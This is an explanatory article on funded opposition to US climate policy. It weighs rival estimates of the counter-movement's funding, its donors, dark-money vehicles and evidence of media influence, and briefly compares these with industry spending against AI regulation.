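# Funded opposition to climate policy and industry money against AI regulation

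## What is a counter-movement, and what was the climate one against?

A counter-movement is an organised effort to stop the changes that a social movement seeks. It usually forms once that movement starts to succeed. A much-studied example is the climate change counter-movement, the sociologist Robert Brulle's name for the US think tanks, trade associations, advocacy groups and other organisations that have opposed mandatory limits on carbon emissions since 1989. Since 2025, executives and investors in artificial intelligence have put large sums into American elections and lobbying against regulation of their industry, which raises the question of whether the climate case can help predict what happens next.

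### Why reform attracts organised opponents

Scholars at first studied counter-movements as movements in their own right. The campaign against abortion had clearly grown in response to the campaign for abortion rights, so sociologists began to study the two together. Simin Fadaee tells this history in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), a collection on the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

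Brulle follows David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996) in defining a counter-movement as a network of people and organisations that shares many of the concerns of the movement it opposes, makes rival demands on the state, and competes with it for press and public attention. Richard Gale put more weight on money in 1986, arguing that counter-movements typically represent economic interests that the reform directly challenges, and that elites often start them. Meyer and Staggenborg's definition covers both a parish campaign and a coal association. Gale's is closer to the climate case, though it gives too little weight to people who had no financial stake and objected on principle.

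Meyer and Staggenborg also describe when a counter-movement is likely: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten somebody's interests, and the threatened group can find political allies to help it organise. The success can fall well short of victory; according to Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert, favourable press coverage or a place on a parliament's agenda is enough to put opponents on alert. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem add that opponents of a successful movement see that collective action works, and copy it.

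Meyer and Staggenborg tie the opposition's survival to how well its leaders can present the dispute as a clash of values. American conservatives did this with climate policy, which many of them saw as a licence for government to intervene throughout the economy and so as a threat to economic liberty. People can care about economic liberty without knowing or minding what a tonne of carbon costs.

Most of this theory grew out of case studies, but one broad statistical study has tested it on climate. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, followed more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018 and asked what predicted the presence of an organisation that opposes climate action. These organisations were more likely in countries with more extensive environmental policy, measured by the age of the environment ministry and the numbers of environmental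 treaties in force, domestic environmental groups and climate laws. Higher oil revenues, higher emissions per head and a larger industrial sector did not make them more likely.

This is decent evidence that opposition follows reform, but it does much less to rule out a role for the fossil-fuel industry. Furuta and Bromley measure only whether a country has any such organisation, so a small website counts the same as a rich trade association, and the United States, home to most of the world's examples, is one country among 160-odd. Countries with strong environmental institutions also tend to have more organisations of every sort, which could explain part of the correlation. Furuta and Bromley adjust for this, though no such adjustment is perfect. Their result bears on where opposition starts, but not on who pays for it or how strong it grows.

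### The start of the climate case

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect was detectable and already changing the climate. That same year, two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

Organised opposition appeared in 1989. The George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, issued the first report of a programme to cast doubt on mainstream climate science. It was an early contrarian think tank, meaning one that disputes that science or the case for acting on it. Companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition the same year to resist limits on emissions. No American law capped carbon emissions at the time, and none was close to passing. Opponents had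 only seen a scientific finding become a government concern within months, so the counter-movement began about as early as one can.

They could move fast because many of the groups and methods they needed already existed. Ranchers and miners in the western states had been fighting federal land rules since the late 1970s. Conservative foundations had spent years building think tanks to argue for lower taxes and lighter regulation. Chemical companies had learned to use public relations against environmental rules after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* turned many Americans against pesticides in 1962. Their campaign against the book failed, which convinced them that they needed to get better at such work.

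Richard Fink, a former president of the Charles Koch Foundation, set out the method in a 1996 article in *Philanthropy Magazine*. University scholars produce abstract ideas. Think tanks turn those ideas into policies for real problems. Activist groups explain the policies in terms citizens can understand and build coalitions to press for them. The stages work on different timescales, from decades for the academic work to a single election or bill for the campaigning. The method isn't specific to climate or to conservatives.

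The word "movement" doesn't quite fit the climate counter-movement. By Fadaee's definition, a social movement is more organised than a crowd and less organised than a formal bureaucracy, but the counter-movement consisted largely of incorporated bodies with payrolls and annual budgets. A good part of what it opposed also consisted of such bodies.

### What stood on the other side

From the 1990s, large American foundations paid for much of the work on how to limit emissions. They worked mainly through the Energy Foundation, which the Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation set up in 1991 to pool their grants. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, describes how the foundations favoured "insider" groups, which work by negotiation, coalition and compromise, over "outsider" groups, which organise the grassroots. Their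 preferred policy was a price on carbon, along with measures to spread renewable power and energy efficiency. We can call the research, staff, organisations and draft policies that such grants pay for in a field *foundation-built expertise*.

The fullest statement of the plan is California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a consultants' report sponsored by six foundations. *Design to Win* drew on consultations with more than 150 experts and recommended a legal cap on carbon emissions, with a market in permits to put a price on emitting. It estimated that more than 30 percent of the necessary cuts would cost more than any likely carbon price, so it also recommended separate rules for power, industry, buildings, transport and forestry. It put existing philanthropic spending on climate at about $200 million a year and asked for roughly $600 million a year more, partly to support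 existing organisations and create expertise country by country. (Nisbet describes the request as a tripling, to a total of just over $600 million, which is less than the report's executive summary asks for.)

The same summary lists barriers that a carbon price would not remove, such as perverse subsidies, badly designed utility regulation and poor channels for information. The list does not include organised political opposition, though this had existed for eighteen years by 2007.

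According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*, the foundation committed $500 million in 2008, the largest single grant in its history, to help create ClimateWorks, which passes money on to other groups. Nisbet counts more than $368 million in climate grants from the network of foundations around the plan between 2008 and 2011. Over half of it went to 25 groups, nearly all professional national organisations that specialised in law and policy analysis. By then the counter-movement had a definite target in the carbon cap that a small set of well-funded professionals was promoting in Washington, and that the climate bill that failed in 2010 would have enacted.

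### The legal vehicles for political money

American political money goes through a few types of legal entity, and the same types appear in the climate and AI disputes. The numbers in the table, such as 501(c)(3), refer to sections of the federal tax code. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects reports on campaign money.

| Vehicle | What it may do in politics | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
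| Charity, 501(c)(3); most think tanks are charities | Publish research and educate the public; lobby within limits; may not support or oppose candidates | A public annual tax return showing spending and grants; the public copy generally omits donors' names |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Lobby without limit for its cause; spend on elections if that is not its main activity | A public tax return without donors' names; election spending to the FEC, with the names of donors who gave for that purpose |
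| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | The same as an advocacy group, on behalf of an industry | The same as an advocacy group; it need not publish a list of members |
| Donor-advised fund, an account at a charity | Pass gifts on, mostly to other charities, as the giver suggests; no campaign spending | The host charity lists its grants, but not whose advice lay behind each one |
| Lobbying firm | Press lawmakers and officials for paying clients, with no ceiling on fees | Quarterly reports to Congress naming clients, fees, and the bills and agencies involved; not which side the client took |
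| Super PAC, a political committee | Raise and spend without limit for or against candidates; may not give them money or coordinate its advertising with them | Regular reports to the FEC on its spending and on every donor of more than $200 |

These are the federal rules. States set their own for lobbying in state capitals and for state elections, and some ask for more.

Charities face limits on lobbying, but tax law does not count nonpartisan research as lobbying, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill. The research must present the facts fairly and must not urge readers to contact their legislators. A think tank can therefore publish paper after paper for or against a carbon cap and remain a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts.

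Private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one family's or company's endowment, work under tighter rules. In *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nisbet complains that the law requires little of them beyond spending 5 percent of their assets a year, filing a financial statement and having an audit. This is somewhat unfair, because foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying, and their tax returns itemise grants and name large contributors. Nisbet's database of 2,502 climate and energy grants draws partly on those returns. The complaint is fairer when applied to how foundations choose their strategies, since they do that in private.

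Dark money is political or advocacy spending whose original source nobody has to disclose. The money usually passes through two organizations or funds in turn. For example, a donor may give to an advocacy group, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the advocacy group to the FEC as its donor. Or a donor may pay into a donor-advised fund, which makes a grant to a think tank. The public record of the grant names the fund's host. Even if every filing is accurate and complete, someone who reads them all may not learn who the original donor was.

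Super PACs spend mainly through independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Two court rulings in early 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, made super PACs possible, so the climate counter-movement did without them for its first two decades. Researchers who study those decades depend heavily on charities' tax returns, which omit most individual donors' names, while those who study AI money can start from FEC reports that name many of the donors within months. Some of the apparent difference between the two cases will come from these differences in the records.

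### Why compare climate with AI

The comparison is of most practical use to those who fund AI policy expertise. Philanthropies now pay for researchers, staff and organisations that draft AI rules, much as the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks did for carbon. Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and executives launched in 2025, spends against candidates who favour strict rules. Organised opposition might discredit the research publicly, defeat the politicians who would act on it, or lobby to remove the important parts of a bill before it passes. Funders want to know which of these it can do, because each calls for a different use of their grants.

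Climate offers more than 35 years of evidence on such questions, while the AI campaign in its present form offers less than two. But the comparison is imperfect in at least two ways. First, some of the money supporting AI regulation comes from an AI company, so the conflict is not simply between industry and reformers. Second, super PACs arrived only in the year the climate bill failed, so the earlier climate record is mostly about think tanks, lobbying and public relations, while much of the new AI money has gone directly into elections.

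## Who paid for the climate counter-movement, and how much?

Most of the public evidence comes from two studies led by Robert Brulle. The 2014 study produced the widely quoted figure of $900 million a year, and the 2021 study arrived at about $36 million. Both figures can be right because the first covers the organisations' total income, while the second attempts to cover only their spending on climate and energy. Neither study could identify the donors behind most of the money.

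### What the $900 million counts

Brulle's 2014 paper, *Institutionalizing delay*, starts from a list of 118 American organisations in the counter-movement. He found tax data for 91 of them for 2003 to 2010 and combined it with records of foundation grants. The combined data showed 5,299 grants from 140 foundations, worth $558 million. Over those eight years, the 91 organisations took in about $7.2 billion from all sources, or just over $900 million a year.

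The $900 million a year is the groups' total income. It includes the whole budget of a think tank that wrote mostly about welfare and taxes and published one paper a year against carbon limits. Trade associations, which represent their members on everything from labour law to health insurance, account for about $5.2 billion of the $7.2 billion. Without them, the average drops to roughly $250 million a year, which still includes money for the remaining groups' work on other subjects.

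Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, the press release for the study, includes Brulle's caveat that not all of the income went to climate work. But newspapers tended to omit the caveat or bury it. The Guardian reported in its headline that conservative groups were spending $1 billion a year to fight climate action, and later changed the figure to "up to $1bn", which was little more accurate.

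In 2017 the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, published *Climate Dollars*, which collects these misreadings and criticizes Brulle's method. Its main complaints about the $900 million are correct, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on the Center's ties or views. Brulle lists the Center as part of the counter-movement. The Center discloses that it has taken money from Exxon and from Koch-related philanthropies, though it says Exxon stopped giving about ten years earlier. It also disputes mainstream climate science at some length.

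Steven Allen, the Center's vice president, reworked the figures for 2010 and calculated that the 91 organisations took in $1.51 billion and spent $1.34 billion. Income therefore overstates their activity, and most of them worked on many issues besides climate. One of the largest was the Intermountain Rural Electric Association, a customer-owned power company in Colorado with an income of $246.5 million. It seems to be on the list mainly because it opposed measures that raise electricity prices and, in 2006, gave $100,000 to support the work of Patrick Michaels, a climatologist and well-known sceptic.

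The Center says the co-operative accounted for over 21 percent of the 2010 total. That is correct for Brulle's total of about $1.2 billion, but the share is nearer 16 percent of the Center's own total of $1.51 billion. Either share is far too high for a body whose business is selling electricity to its members.

Allen then estimated how much of the spending concerned climate. He used tax filings, press mentions, websites and annual reports, and asked those of the organisations' spokesmen he could reach. He concluded that at most 5 to 6 percent went on engaging the public about climate science. That is $67 million to $80 million of the $1.34 billion spent, which the Center rounds up to $0.1 billion.

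This estimate has problems too. An organisation under attack for climate denial has reason to play down its climate work, though Allen says he checked what spokesmen told him against the other evidence. More seriously, engaging the public about science is a narrow definition. A trade association can campaign against a carbon cap on grounds of cost without mentioning the science. The Center's note on methods describes a wider definition that includes work on pipelines and renewable fuels by any group with sceptical views, so it's unclear exactly what the 5 to 6 percent covers.

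Capital Research Center also argues that some organisations shouldn't be on Brulle's list. Its main example is the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a large Washington think tank whose scholars have argued in print for a carbon tax. But a think tank can employ people on both sides of a question. Still, the example shows that we can infer little about how a particular dollar was used from the fact that it went to an organisation on the list. AEI accounts for about an eighth of the listed organisations' total income once trade associations are excluded.

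### How much went on climate

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, reviewed 508 candidate organisations to separate the climate work from the rest. They found no sign that 380 had engaged with climate change, and kept the other 128. These are all charities or advocacy groups, because the study left out trade associations. The 128 groups received $9.77 billion in contributions between 2003 and 2018. The yearly amount rose from $357 million to $808 million, and the study gives the average as $616 million.

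Grant records rarely include a grant's purpose, so the researchers looked at what the organisations produced. They downloaded all of the organisations' available websites, which gave them more than 615,000 documents, and sorted these with a topic model. Without a preset list of subjects, the model groups words that tend to appear together, such as "carbon", "emissions" and "warming", into topics. It then scores each document by how much of it belongs to each topic. The researchers built the model on a sample of 20,000 documents and ran it on the rest.

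A document counted as climate work if climate or energy topics were the most prominent in it. For each organisation and year, the team multiplied the share of such documents by the organisation's spending. A group that spent $10 million in a year when 12 percent of its documents were mainly about climate or energy would add $1.2 million to the estimate. The total for all the groups averages $36 million a year. It peaks at $57 million in 2012 and then declines. Total contributions also peaked in 2012, at $811 million, but were almost as high in 2018 ($808 million), so they are a poor guide to the trend in climate spending as well as the amount.

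The study states that climate and energy make up about 8 percent of total funding, but $36 million is only about 6 percent of $616 million, and the study does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the researchers multiplied the document shares by spending, whereas the $616 million is contributions. Another is that the 8 percent may be a plain average of the groups' document shares. *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, an Inside Philanthropy article that draws on an interview with Brulle, describes it that way. A plain average gives a small climate group the same weight as the Heritage Foundation, a far bigger conservative think tank that works on nearly everything. The dollar figure is more useful than the percentage.

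The larger worry is that counting documents may be a poor way to estimate spending. A blog post counts the same as a two-year study, and a private briefing for a senator doesn't count at all. Some of the documents on energy will have had nothing to do with blocking climate policy, and the total presumably counts AEI's papers in favour of a carbon tax as obstruction. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it. The method could be badly wrong for a single organisation, but across 128 of them it is probably accurate enough to distinguish $36 million from $360 million.

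An older estimate, from Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011), gives some support. Nisbet used the accounts and annual reports of 42 opponents of the carbon cap to judge what share of each one's 2009 spending concerned climate and energy. Nisbet chose 10 percent for most think tanks and 80 percent for a few known mainly for climate work, such as the Heartland Institute. This put climate and energy spending at about $36 million for think tanks and $5 million for advocacy groups. The percentages are educated guesses, and the two estimates cover different lists of organisations, but it is mildly reassuring that such different methods give similar results.

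Nisbet also estimated that six trade associations spent $219 million on climate and energy, none of which is included in the $36 million a year. This estimate depends more heavily on guesses, such as that half of the American Petroleum Institute's spending, a quarter of the US Chamber of Commerce's and all of the American Coalition for Clean Coal's went to climate and energy. Even if the true figure were half that large, the trade associations would still have spent more than twice as much on these issues as the think tanks and advocacy groups combined.

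| Estimate | Amount a year | Whose money, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Brulle (2014) | just over $900 million | All income of 91 organisations, including trade associations, 2003–2010 |
| The same, without trade associations | about $250 million | All income of the other organisations |
| Capital Research Center | $67–80 million | Spending by the same 91 on public engagement about climate science, 2010 |
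| Brulle and colleagues | $616 million | All contributions to 128 charities and advocacy groups, 2003–2018 |
| The same, climate and energy only | about $36 million | Estimated spending by the 128 on climate and energy |
| Nisbet | about $41 million | Spending by think tanks and advocacy groups on climate and energy, 2009 |
| The same, trade associations | about $219 million | Spending by six trade associations on climate and energy, 2009 |

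The $900 million and $36 million figures differ in which groups, years and activities they count. Excluding trade associations lowers the $900 million to $250 million. Using the 2021 study's longer list of groups and later years raises it to $616 million. Only part of that rise is growth, since the 128 groups on the longer list were already receiving $357 million in 2003. Counting only climate and energy work then removes about 94 percent, leaving about $36 million.

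The Center's 5 to 6 percent is close to the 6 percent implied by the 2021 study partly by luck, because the Center used a different definition of climate work and calculated its share from a total inflated by trade associations and a power company. Both figures still indicate that climate was a small part of what these organisations did, which is the most important point for anyone who wants to quote the $900 million.

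### Who gave the traceable money

The money that researchers can trace comes from foundations. The 2021 study found 49,354 grants from 3,787 foundations, worth $2.65 billion in total. The top 1 percent of these foundations gave 67 percent of the money. Seven organisations received half of the total, and AEI, Heritage and the Hoover Institution together received nearly a third.

The largest source was a pair of linked donor-advised funds, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which gave 13.7 percent of all grants. The Scaife foundations, the Bradley Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust each gave 3 to 4 percent, according to the Inside Philanthropy article, and the main Koch foundations gave about 2 percent. ExxonMobil's foundation gave about 1 percent.

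Donors Trust serves conservative and libertarian donors and does not reveal who they are. In Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*, Whitney Ball, its president at the time of the first study, said that many were individuals from the business world and that there are good reasons to give anonymously. Ball also complained that Brulle's totals were inflated because one large yearly grant to AEI had nothing to do with global warming. The Capital Research Center later made the same objection to the $900 million figure, and the objection is just as fair when applied to grants.

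In the data from Brulle's 2014 paper, ExxonMobil's foundation gave 4.7 percent of the grants in 2003 and nothing by 2008. Over the whole period, 2003 to 2010, the share from Donors Trust and Donors Capital rose from 3.3 to 23.7 percent. The timing makes it natural to suspect that Exxon kept giving but hid it.

Brulle could not show that Exxon's money had moved to Donors Trust, because that would have required knowing who paid into it. The same pattern would appear if Exxon had stopped giving, as the company says it did with several think tanks in the mid-2000s, while other conservatives began to give anonymously. Even if all of Exxon's former share had moved to Donors Trust, it would explain less than a quarter of the rise. Nor does the zero for 2008 prove that Exxon had stopped paying, since a company can also give directly rather than through its foundation, and those gifts would not appear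 in a database of foundation grants.

The rest of the money is even harder to trace. Brulle and colleagues report that 74 percent of contributions to the 128 groups came from completely unidentified sources. Including donor-advised funds raises this to more than three-quarters. The press release for the 2014 study gives a similar figure, about 75 percent of income, but seems to exclude trade associations. Identifiable foundation support averaged $64 million a year, which is 7 percent of the $900 million total but about a quarter of the $250 million that remains without the trade associations.

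"Unidentified" donors include small donors as well as large ones, because public tax returns name neither. A group that raises money by direct mail may have many thousands of unidentified donors who aren't hiding anything. Brulle told Inside Philanthropy that he suspects large cheques from a few wealthy people, but that "there's no way to prove it". He may well be right, since large gifts usually make up most of what a think tank raises. But the 74 percent reflects how little the law requires charities to disclose, and nobody has worked out how much of it came from people who took steps to conceal themselves.

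### Did environmental groups have more money?

After the climate bill failed in 2010, many environmentalists blamed their opponents' wealth. Nisbet used a grant from the Nathan Cummings Foundation to compare the two sides' finances, and concluded that environmental groups had more money. In 2009 they took in $1.7 billion, while the conservative groups and trade associations that opposed the carbon cap took in $907 million. Environmental groups spent an estimated $394 million on climate and energy, and their opponents spent an estimated $259 million. Nisbet suggested that the effort to pass the bill "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history".

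Brulle had agreed to review the report before publication, but he withdrew his name and returned his $500 fee. He told the New York Times that the total for environmental groups included money for buying land, protecting habitat, running outdoor education centres and maintaining hiking trails. He also pointed to the legal limits on charities' lobbying.

Brulle was plainly right about revenue. The Nature Conservancy, which mostly buys and manages land, accounts for about a third of the $1.7 billion. The estimate for climate and energy spending is more defensible, since Nisbet counted only 10 percent of the Conservancy's spending towards it, but it has weaknesses too. In Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), the social scientist Thomas Webler checks the figure for the World Wildlife Fund. Nisbet assumed that the Fund had spent about $22 million on climate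 and energy. Its tax return showed some $20 million for public education of every kind, and most of the remaining programme money went to conservation in the field. The estimate would be right only if nearly all of the Fund's public education had been about climate.

The Grist article is itself partisan. Joe Romm, who wrote it, worked for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that had campaigned for the bill. But one of his calculations relies almost wholly on Nisbet's numbers. Organisations that were free to lobby without limit accounted for 19 percent of climate spending by the environmental groups and about 85 percent on the other side, where trade associations dominated. The opponents therefore had about three times as much of the money that is most useful in a fight over a bill, roughly $220 million against $75 million, not counting what companies spent on their own lobbying.

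Even this comparison is imperfect, because a group that is free to spend money on lobbying doesn't necessarily do so, but it is still a better guide to the 2009 contest than total revenue. Nisbet reported these restrictions clearly in the body of the study, so it is odd that the study still included the "best-financed" claim.

Capital Research Center accuses Brulle of a double standard, since he objected to Nisbet's use of total budgets in 2011 and then published the same kind of total in 2014. The charge is fair, because both totals include large organisations that mostly do other things, such as buying wetlands or supplying electricity. The Center then applies the same crude method to 2010 and reports $3.7 billion for environmental groups and $1.5 billion for their opponents. It also compares both figures with $166 billion of federal spending on climate between 1993 and 2014. Most of that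 money paid for technology, tax credits and similar programmes, which are no more political advocacy than the Nature Conservancy's land purchases are.

### Long grants and short ones

The way foundations give may matter as much as the amount. Brulle and colleagues argue that conservative foundations have spent decades building institutions. They trace this approach to the John M. Olin Foundation, an early conservative funder whose "Fat Memo" favoured steady support for think tanks and public intellectuals with a consistent message. They say progressive foundations pay for individual research projects and short campaigns, and so end up with a looser network of organisations.

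Kevin Laskowski of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a group that monitors foundations, drew the same contrast in Scientific American. Conservative funders tend to make large grants for general operating costs, year after year, while liberal ones fund particular purposes for a fixed period. An organisation with a general grant can put its staff on a new bill the week it appears, but one that depends on project grants has to finish those projects and apply for the next grant.

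The evidence for the conservative half of this contrast is decent. The three largest recipients in the 2021 study are the same as in the 2014 study, and the leading foundations have changed little, though some agreement is inevitable because the two studies share eight years of data. The evidence for the progressive half is thinner, because the 2021 data contain no progressive organisations and the researchers rely on earlier scholarship to describe what progressive foundations do.

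Nisbet's study of nine foundations aligned with the *Design to Win* plan found that they had been as strategic as the Koch brothers and had spent more than ten times as much. Nisbet therefore disputes the common view that conservative donors are disciplined and liberal ones unfocused. The nine foundations gave $34.6 million to the Bipartisan Policy Center alone between 2008 and 2010, while Koch-affiliated foundations gave $31.3 million to all conservative organisations between 2005 and 2009. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets nine of the country's richest environmental funders against one family, but the figures do show that green philanthropy had money and a strategy.

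These two accounts can both be true, because a foundation can choose its target carefully and still fund the work one project at a time. Nisbet's figures concern the focus of the funding and give little information about how long grants lasted or how freely recipients could use them. The claim about long and short grants is plausible, and philanthropy researchers make it, but none of these studies measures the length and conditions of grants on both sides. It is therefore still a hypothesis, though a good one, for anyone drawing lessons for other fields.

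### How much of it was fossil-fuel money?

The funding of trade associations is fairly clear. The American Petroleum Institute, the American Coalition for Clean Coal and the National Mining Association represent oil, coal and mining interests, and their members pay for them. Nisbet estimates that the three spent about $152 million on climate and energy in 2009, nearly 60 percent of the total for all 42 opponents. Some of the Petroleum Institute's members supported the carbon cap, so their dues helped fund opposition to a policy they favored. Still, "fossil-fuel-funded" is a reasonable description of the campaign against the 2009 bill as a whole, including the trade associations.

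ExxonMobil's foundation supplied only about 1 percent of the traceable grants to the think tanks between 2003 and 2018. Several of the larger donors made their fortunes outside the fossil fuel industry: the Bradley money came from industrial controls, the Searle money from pharmaceuticals and the DeVos money from Amway, which sells household goods. These foundations funded a broad programme of smaller government that included opposition to carbon limits.

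The Kochs are hard to classify, since they owned an oil-refining business and also held strong libertarian views. *Koch and Climate Obstruction* (Gibson and Brulle, 2024) sets out a timeline of the company's lobbying, public relations and support for climate denial, which makes it difficult to attribute the family's giving to their libertarian views alone. Even if both the Koch and the ExxonMobil foundations are counted as fossil-fuel donors, their grants come to less than 1 percent of the $9.77 billion that the 128 groups received. The true share must be higher, because companies and their owners also give in ways that leave no public trace. It could be much higher, because about three-quarters of contributions are unidentified. The evidence is consistent with almost any figure in that range, so any specific estimate is a guess.

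A grant that would be trivial to Heritage could keep a small climate group open, and Justin Farrell's studies of what corporate-funded groups wrote suggest that the source of money matters as well as the amount. In 2021, Greenpeace UK's journalists secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that the company had joined "shadow groups" to work against early climate efforts. Exxon replied that the statements did not represent its positions. The recording is good evidence that Exxon took part, but it does not show how much the company paid.

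More recent research has clarified the connections between funders and organisations but has not filled the gap in the funding records. *Where Ideology Meets Private Interest* (2024), by Hall, Loy and colleagues, combined data on board members, donations and published texts. It found that foundations give more, and more often, to organisations they already have links with, and described the counter-movement as bringing together three communities that obstruct climate action in complementary ways. These findings fit a mixture of ideological and commercial funders better than a front for one industry. The scholarly chapter *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) likewise attributes the funding to conservative foundations as well as the fossil-fuel industry and other interest groups.

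*Fossil Fuel Front Group Field Guide* (2026), by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, examines 38 groups that filed court briefs supporting Suncor and ExxonMobil, two oil companies fighting a lawsuit over climate damage in Colorado. Consumer Watchdog found that 25 of the 38 had documented ties to fossil-fuel, Koch or dark-money funders. This is a very broad category of funders, which would include a libertarian retailer who gives through Donors Trust as well as an oil company. Eleven groups had ties to ExxonMobil itself, though for some of them the tie may be a shared board member rather than a payment.

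## Did the money create public doubt about climate science?

Many scholars think that a great many people believed what the funded organisations published, though records of who paid those organisations are not evidence of this. *Foundations of climate change denial*, an article on the roots of the counter-movement, cites a national poll in which only 53 percent of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, while 25 percent said scientists disagree a lot about it. The article attributes this misunderstanding largely to the counter-movement.

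For the money to have created public doubt, it must have shaped or increased what the organisations it funded wrote, their writing must have reached journalists and politicians, and the public must have come to doubt the science because of it. There is good evidence that the organisations produced most of the contrarian writing and that newspapers carried some of it. The evidence that it directly changed many people's minds is much weaker, and several studies suggest that politicians had more influence on public opinion.

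### From money to texts

According to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of the research, 130 of the 141 books promoting environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005 had links to conservative think tanks. Think tanks rely largely on donations, so money made much of this writing possible, but it is harder to show that particular donors affected what the writers said.

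For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell listed 164 organisations that had promoted contrarian views about climate change and 4,556 people with ties to them, such as board members. He then collected 40,785 texts the organisations had written about climate between 1993 and 2013, from press releases to conference transcripts.

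Tax records showed which groups had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, puts the number at 84, about half of the groups. Farrell used a topic model to identify themes in the texts, as Brulle and colleagues later did. He could then compare how much space the funded and unfunded groups gave to each theme, and how this changed over the years.

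The funded groups were more likely to produce polarising texts, and their themes also differed. For example, they increasingly wrote that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide has benefits.

DeSmog's *Research Confirms ExxonMobil, Koch-funded Climate Denial Echo Chamber Polluted Mainstream Media* (2015) said Farrell's paper showed "beyond a doubt" that the two donors were the key funders of climate disinformation think tanks. The paper can't support that claim, because it compares groups that took money from the two donors with groups that did not, and so cannot rank those donors against all the others. The abstract also goes beyond the data when it describes funding as influencing what the groups wrote.

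But Exxon and the Kochs chose whom to support. A company that likes the argument that carbon dioxide is good for crops can look for a group that already makes it. Funded groups would then write differently from the others even if the grants had no effect on their writing. Farrell's measure of funding seems to be a single yes or no for the whole period, so it is difficult to tell whether a group's writing changed after its first grant. Some of the "unfunded" groups may also have had money from coal companies, or from oil companies through a donor-advised fund, which would make the comparison less accurate and could hide part of a real effect.

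A better test would follow the same groups over time. Exxon's foundation had stopped its grants to the counter-movement by 2008, so researchers could check whether the groups it dropped changed what they wrote about. If their topics stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that Exxon's money had been steering them. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* compared think tanks' specific claims with Brulle's funding data, but gaps in those data left only 14 observations, too few for firm conclusions.

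Most likely, donors and writers with similar views found each other, and the money let the writers produce more. The money would then have mattered even if Exxon did not dictate the content, because a think tank that can afford ten analysts instead of two will publish much more.

### From texts to the news and politicians

*Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) compared the same 40,785 texts with news and political texts about climate, including 14,943 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Times and USA Today, 1,930 presidential documents and speeches, and 7,786 texts from the floor of Congress.

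The method is called latent semantic analysis. It turns each text into a list of numbers that records which words appear and how often, and then compresses the lists so that texts with related vocabulary end up close together. The similarity of two texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Farrell scored each contrarian text's similarity to the news and political texts of the same year, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and averaged the results.

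News coverage scored between 0.15 and 0.25 for similarity to the contrarian texts, and the similarity grew over the period. Presidents' language also moved closer to those texts, from a lower starting level. Farrell found no discernible growth in similarity in Congress, where a carbon cap would have to pass.

Groups with Exxon or Koch ties resembled the news more than other groups, even after adjustments for age, assets, type and network position. In the fullest version of the analysis, a tie adds a modest 3.29 points, apparently on a 100-point scale, about as much as the resemblance grew for all groups in seven years. Being an advocacy group adds about 8 points compared with being neither an advocacy group nor a think tank.

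None of this shows that journalists were repeating contrarian claims. An article that quotes a claim to rebut it will share the claim's vocabulary, and two articles that take opposite sides on the same bill will share vocabulary too. Presidential language also grew more similar to contrarian language, but Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, who both wanted action on climate, held office for well over half of the period, so the growing resemblance can't mean that presidents were simply adopting contrarian views. The news could also have influenced the think tanks, since they write a lot of their material in response to it.

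Farrell also measured how central each group was to the network by counting how often it lay on the shortest chain of shared contacts between two other groups. Groups with Exxon or Koch money were more central, but the amount they received made no significant difference. Farrell interprets this as a sign that groups entered an influential circle by receiving corporate money. The result fits equally well with donors choosing groups that were already well connected, and if the money had made groups more central, one would expect larger amounts to have a larger effect.

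Copied wording is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording. EcoWatch's *New Study Finds Climate Change Denial Received Disproportionate Media Coverage for Decades* describes research by the sociologist Rachel Wetts. She used plagiarism-detection software to look for passages from 1,768 press releases, dated 1985 to 2013, in nearly 35,000 articles from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today. Opponents of climate action got more than their share of the coverage. It is fairly clear that newspapers took the shared wording from the releases, though they may have gone on to criticise it.

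Another study matched 386 prominent contrarians with 386 scientists and counted their appearances in about 100,000 news items from 2000 to 2016. The contrarians got roughly 50 percent more attention. The Jakarta Post's *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (2019) reports that they were only slightly ahead in a select group of mainstream outlets. The list of contrarians also included politicians and business people, who are in the news for many reasons besides their views on climate.

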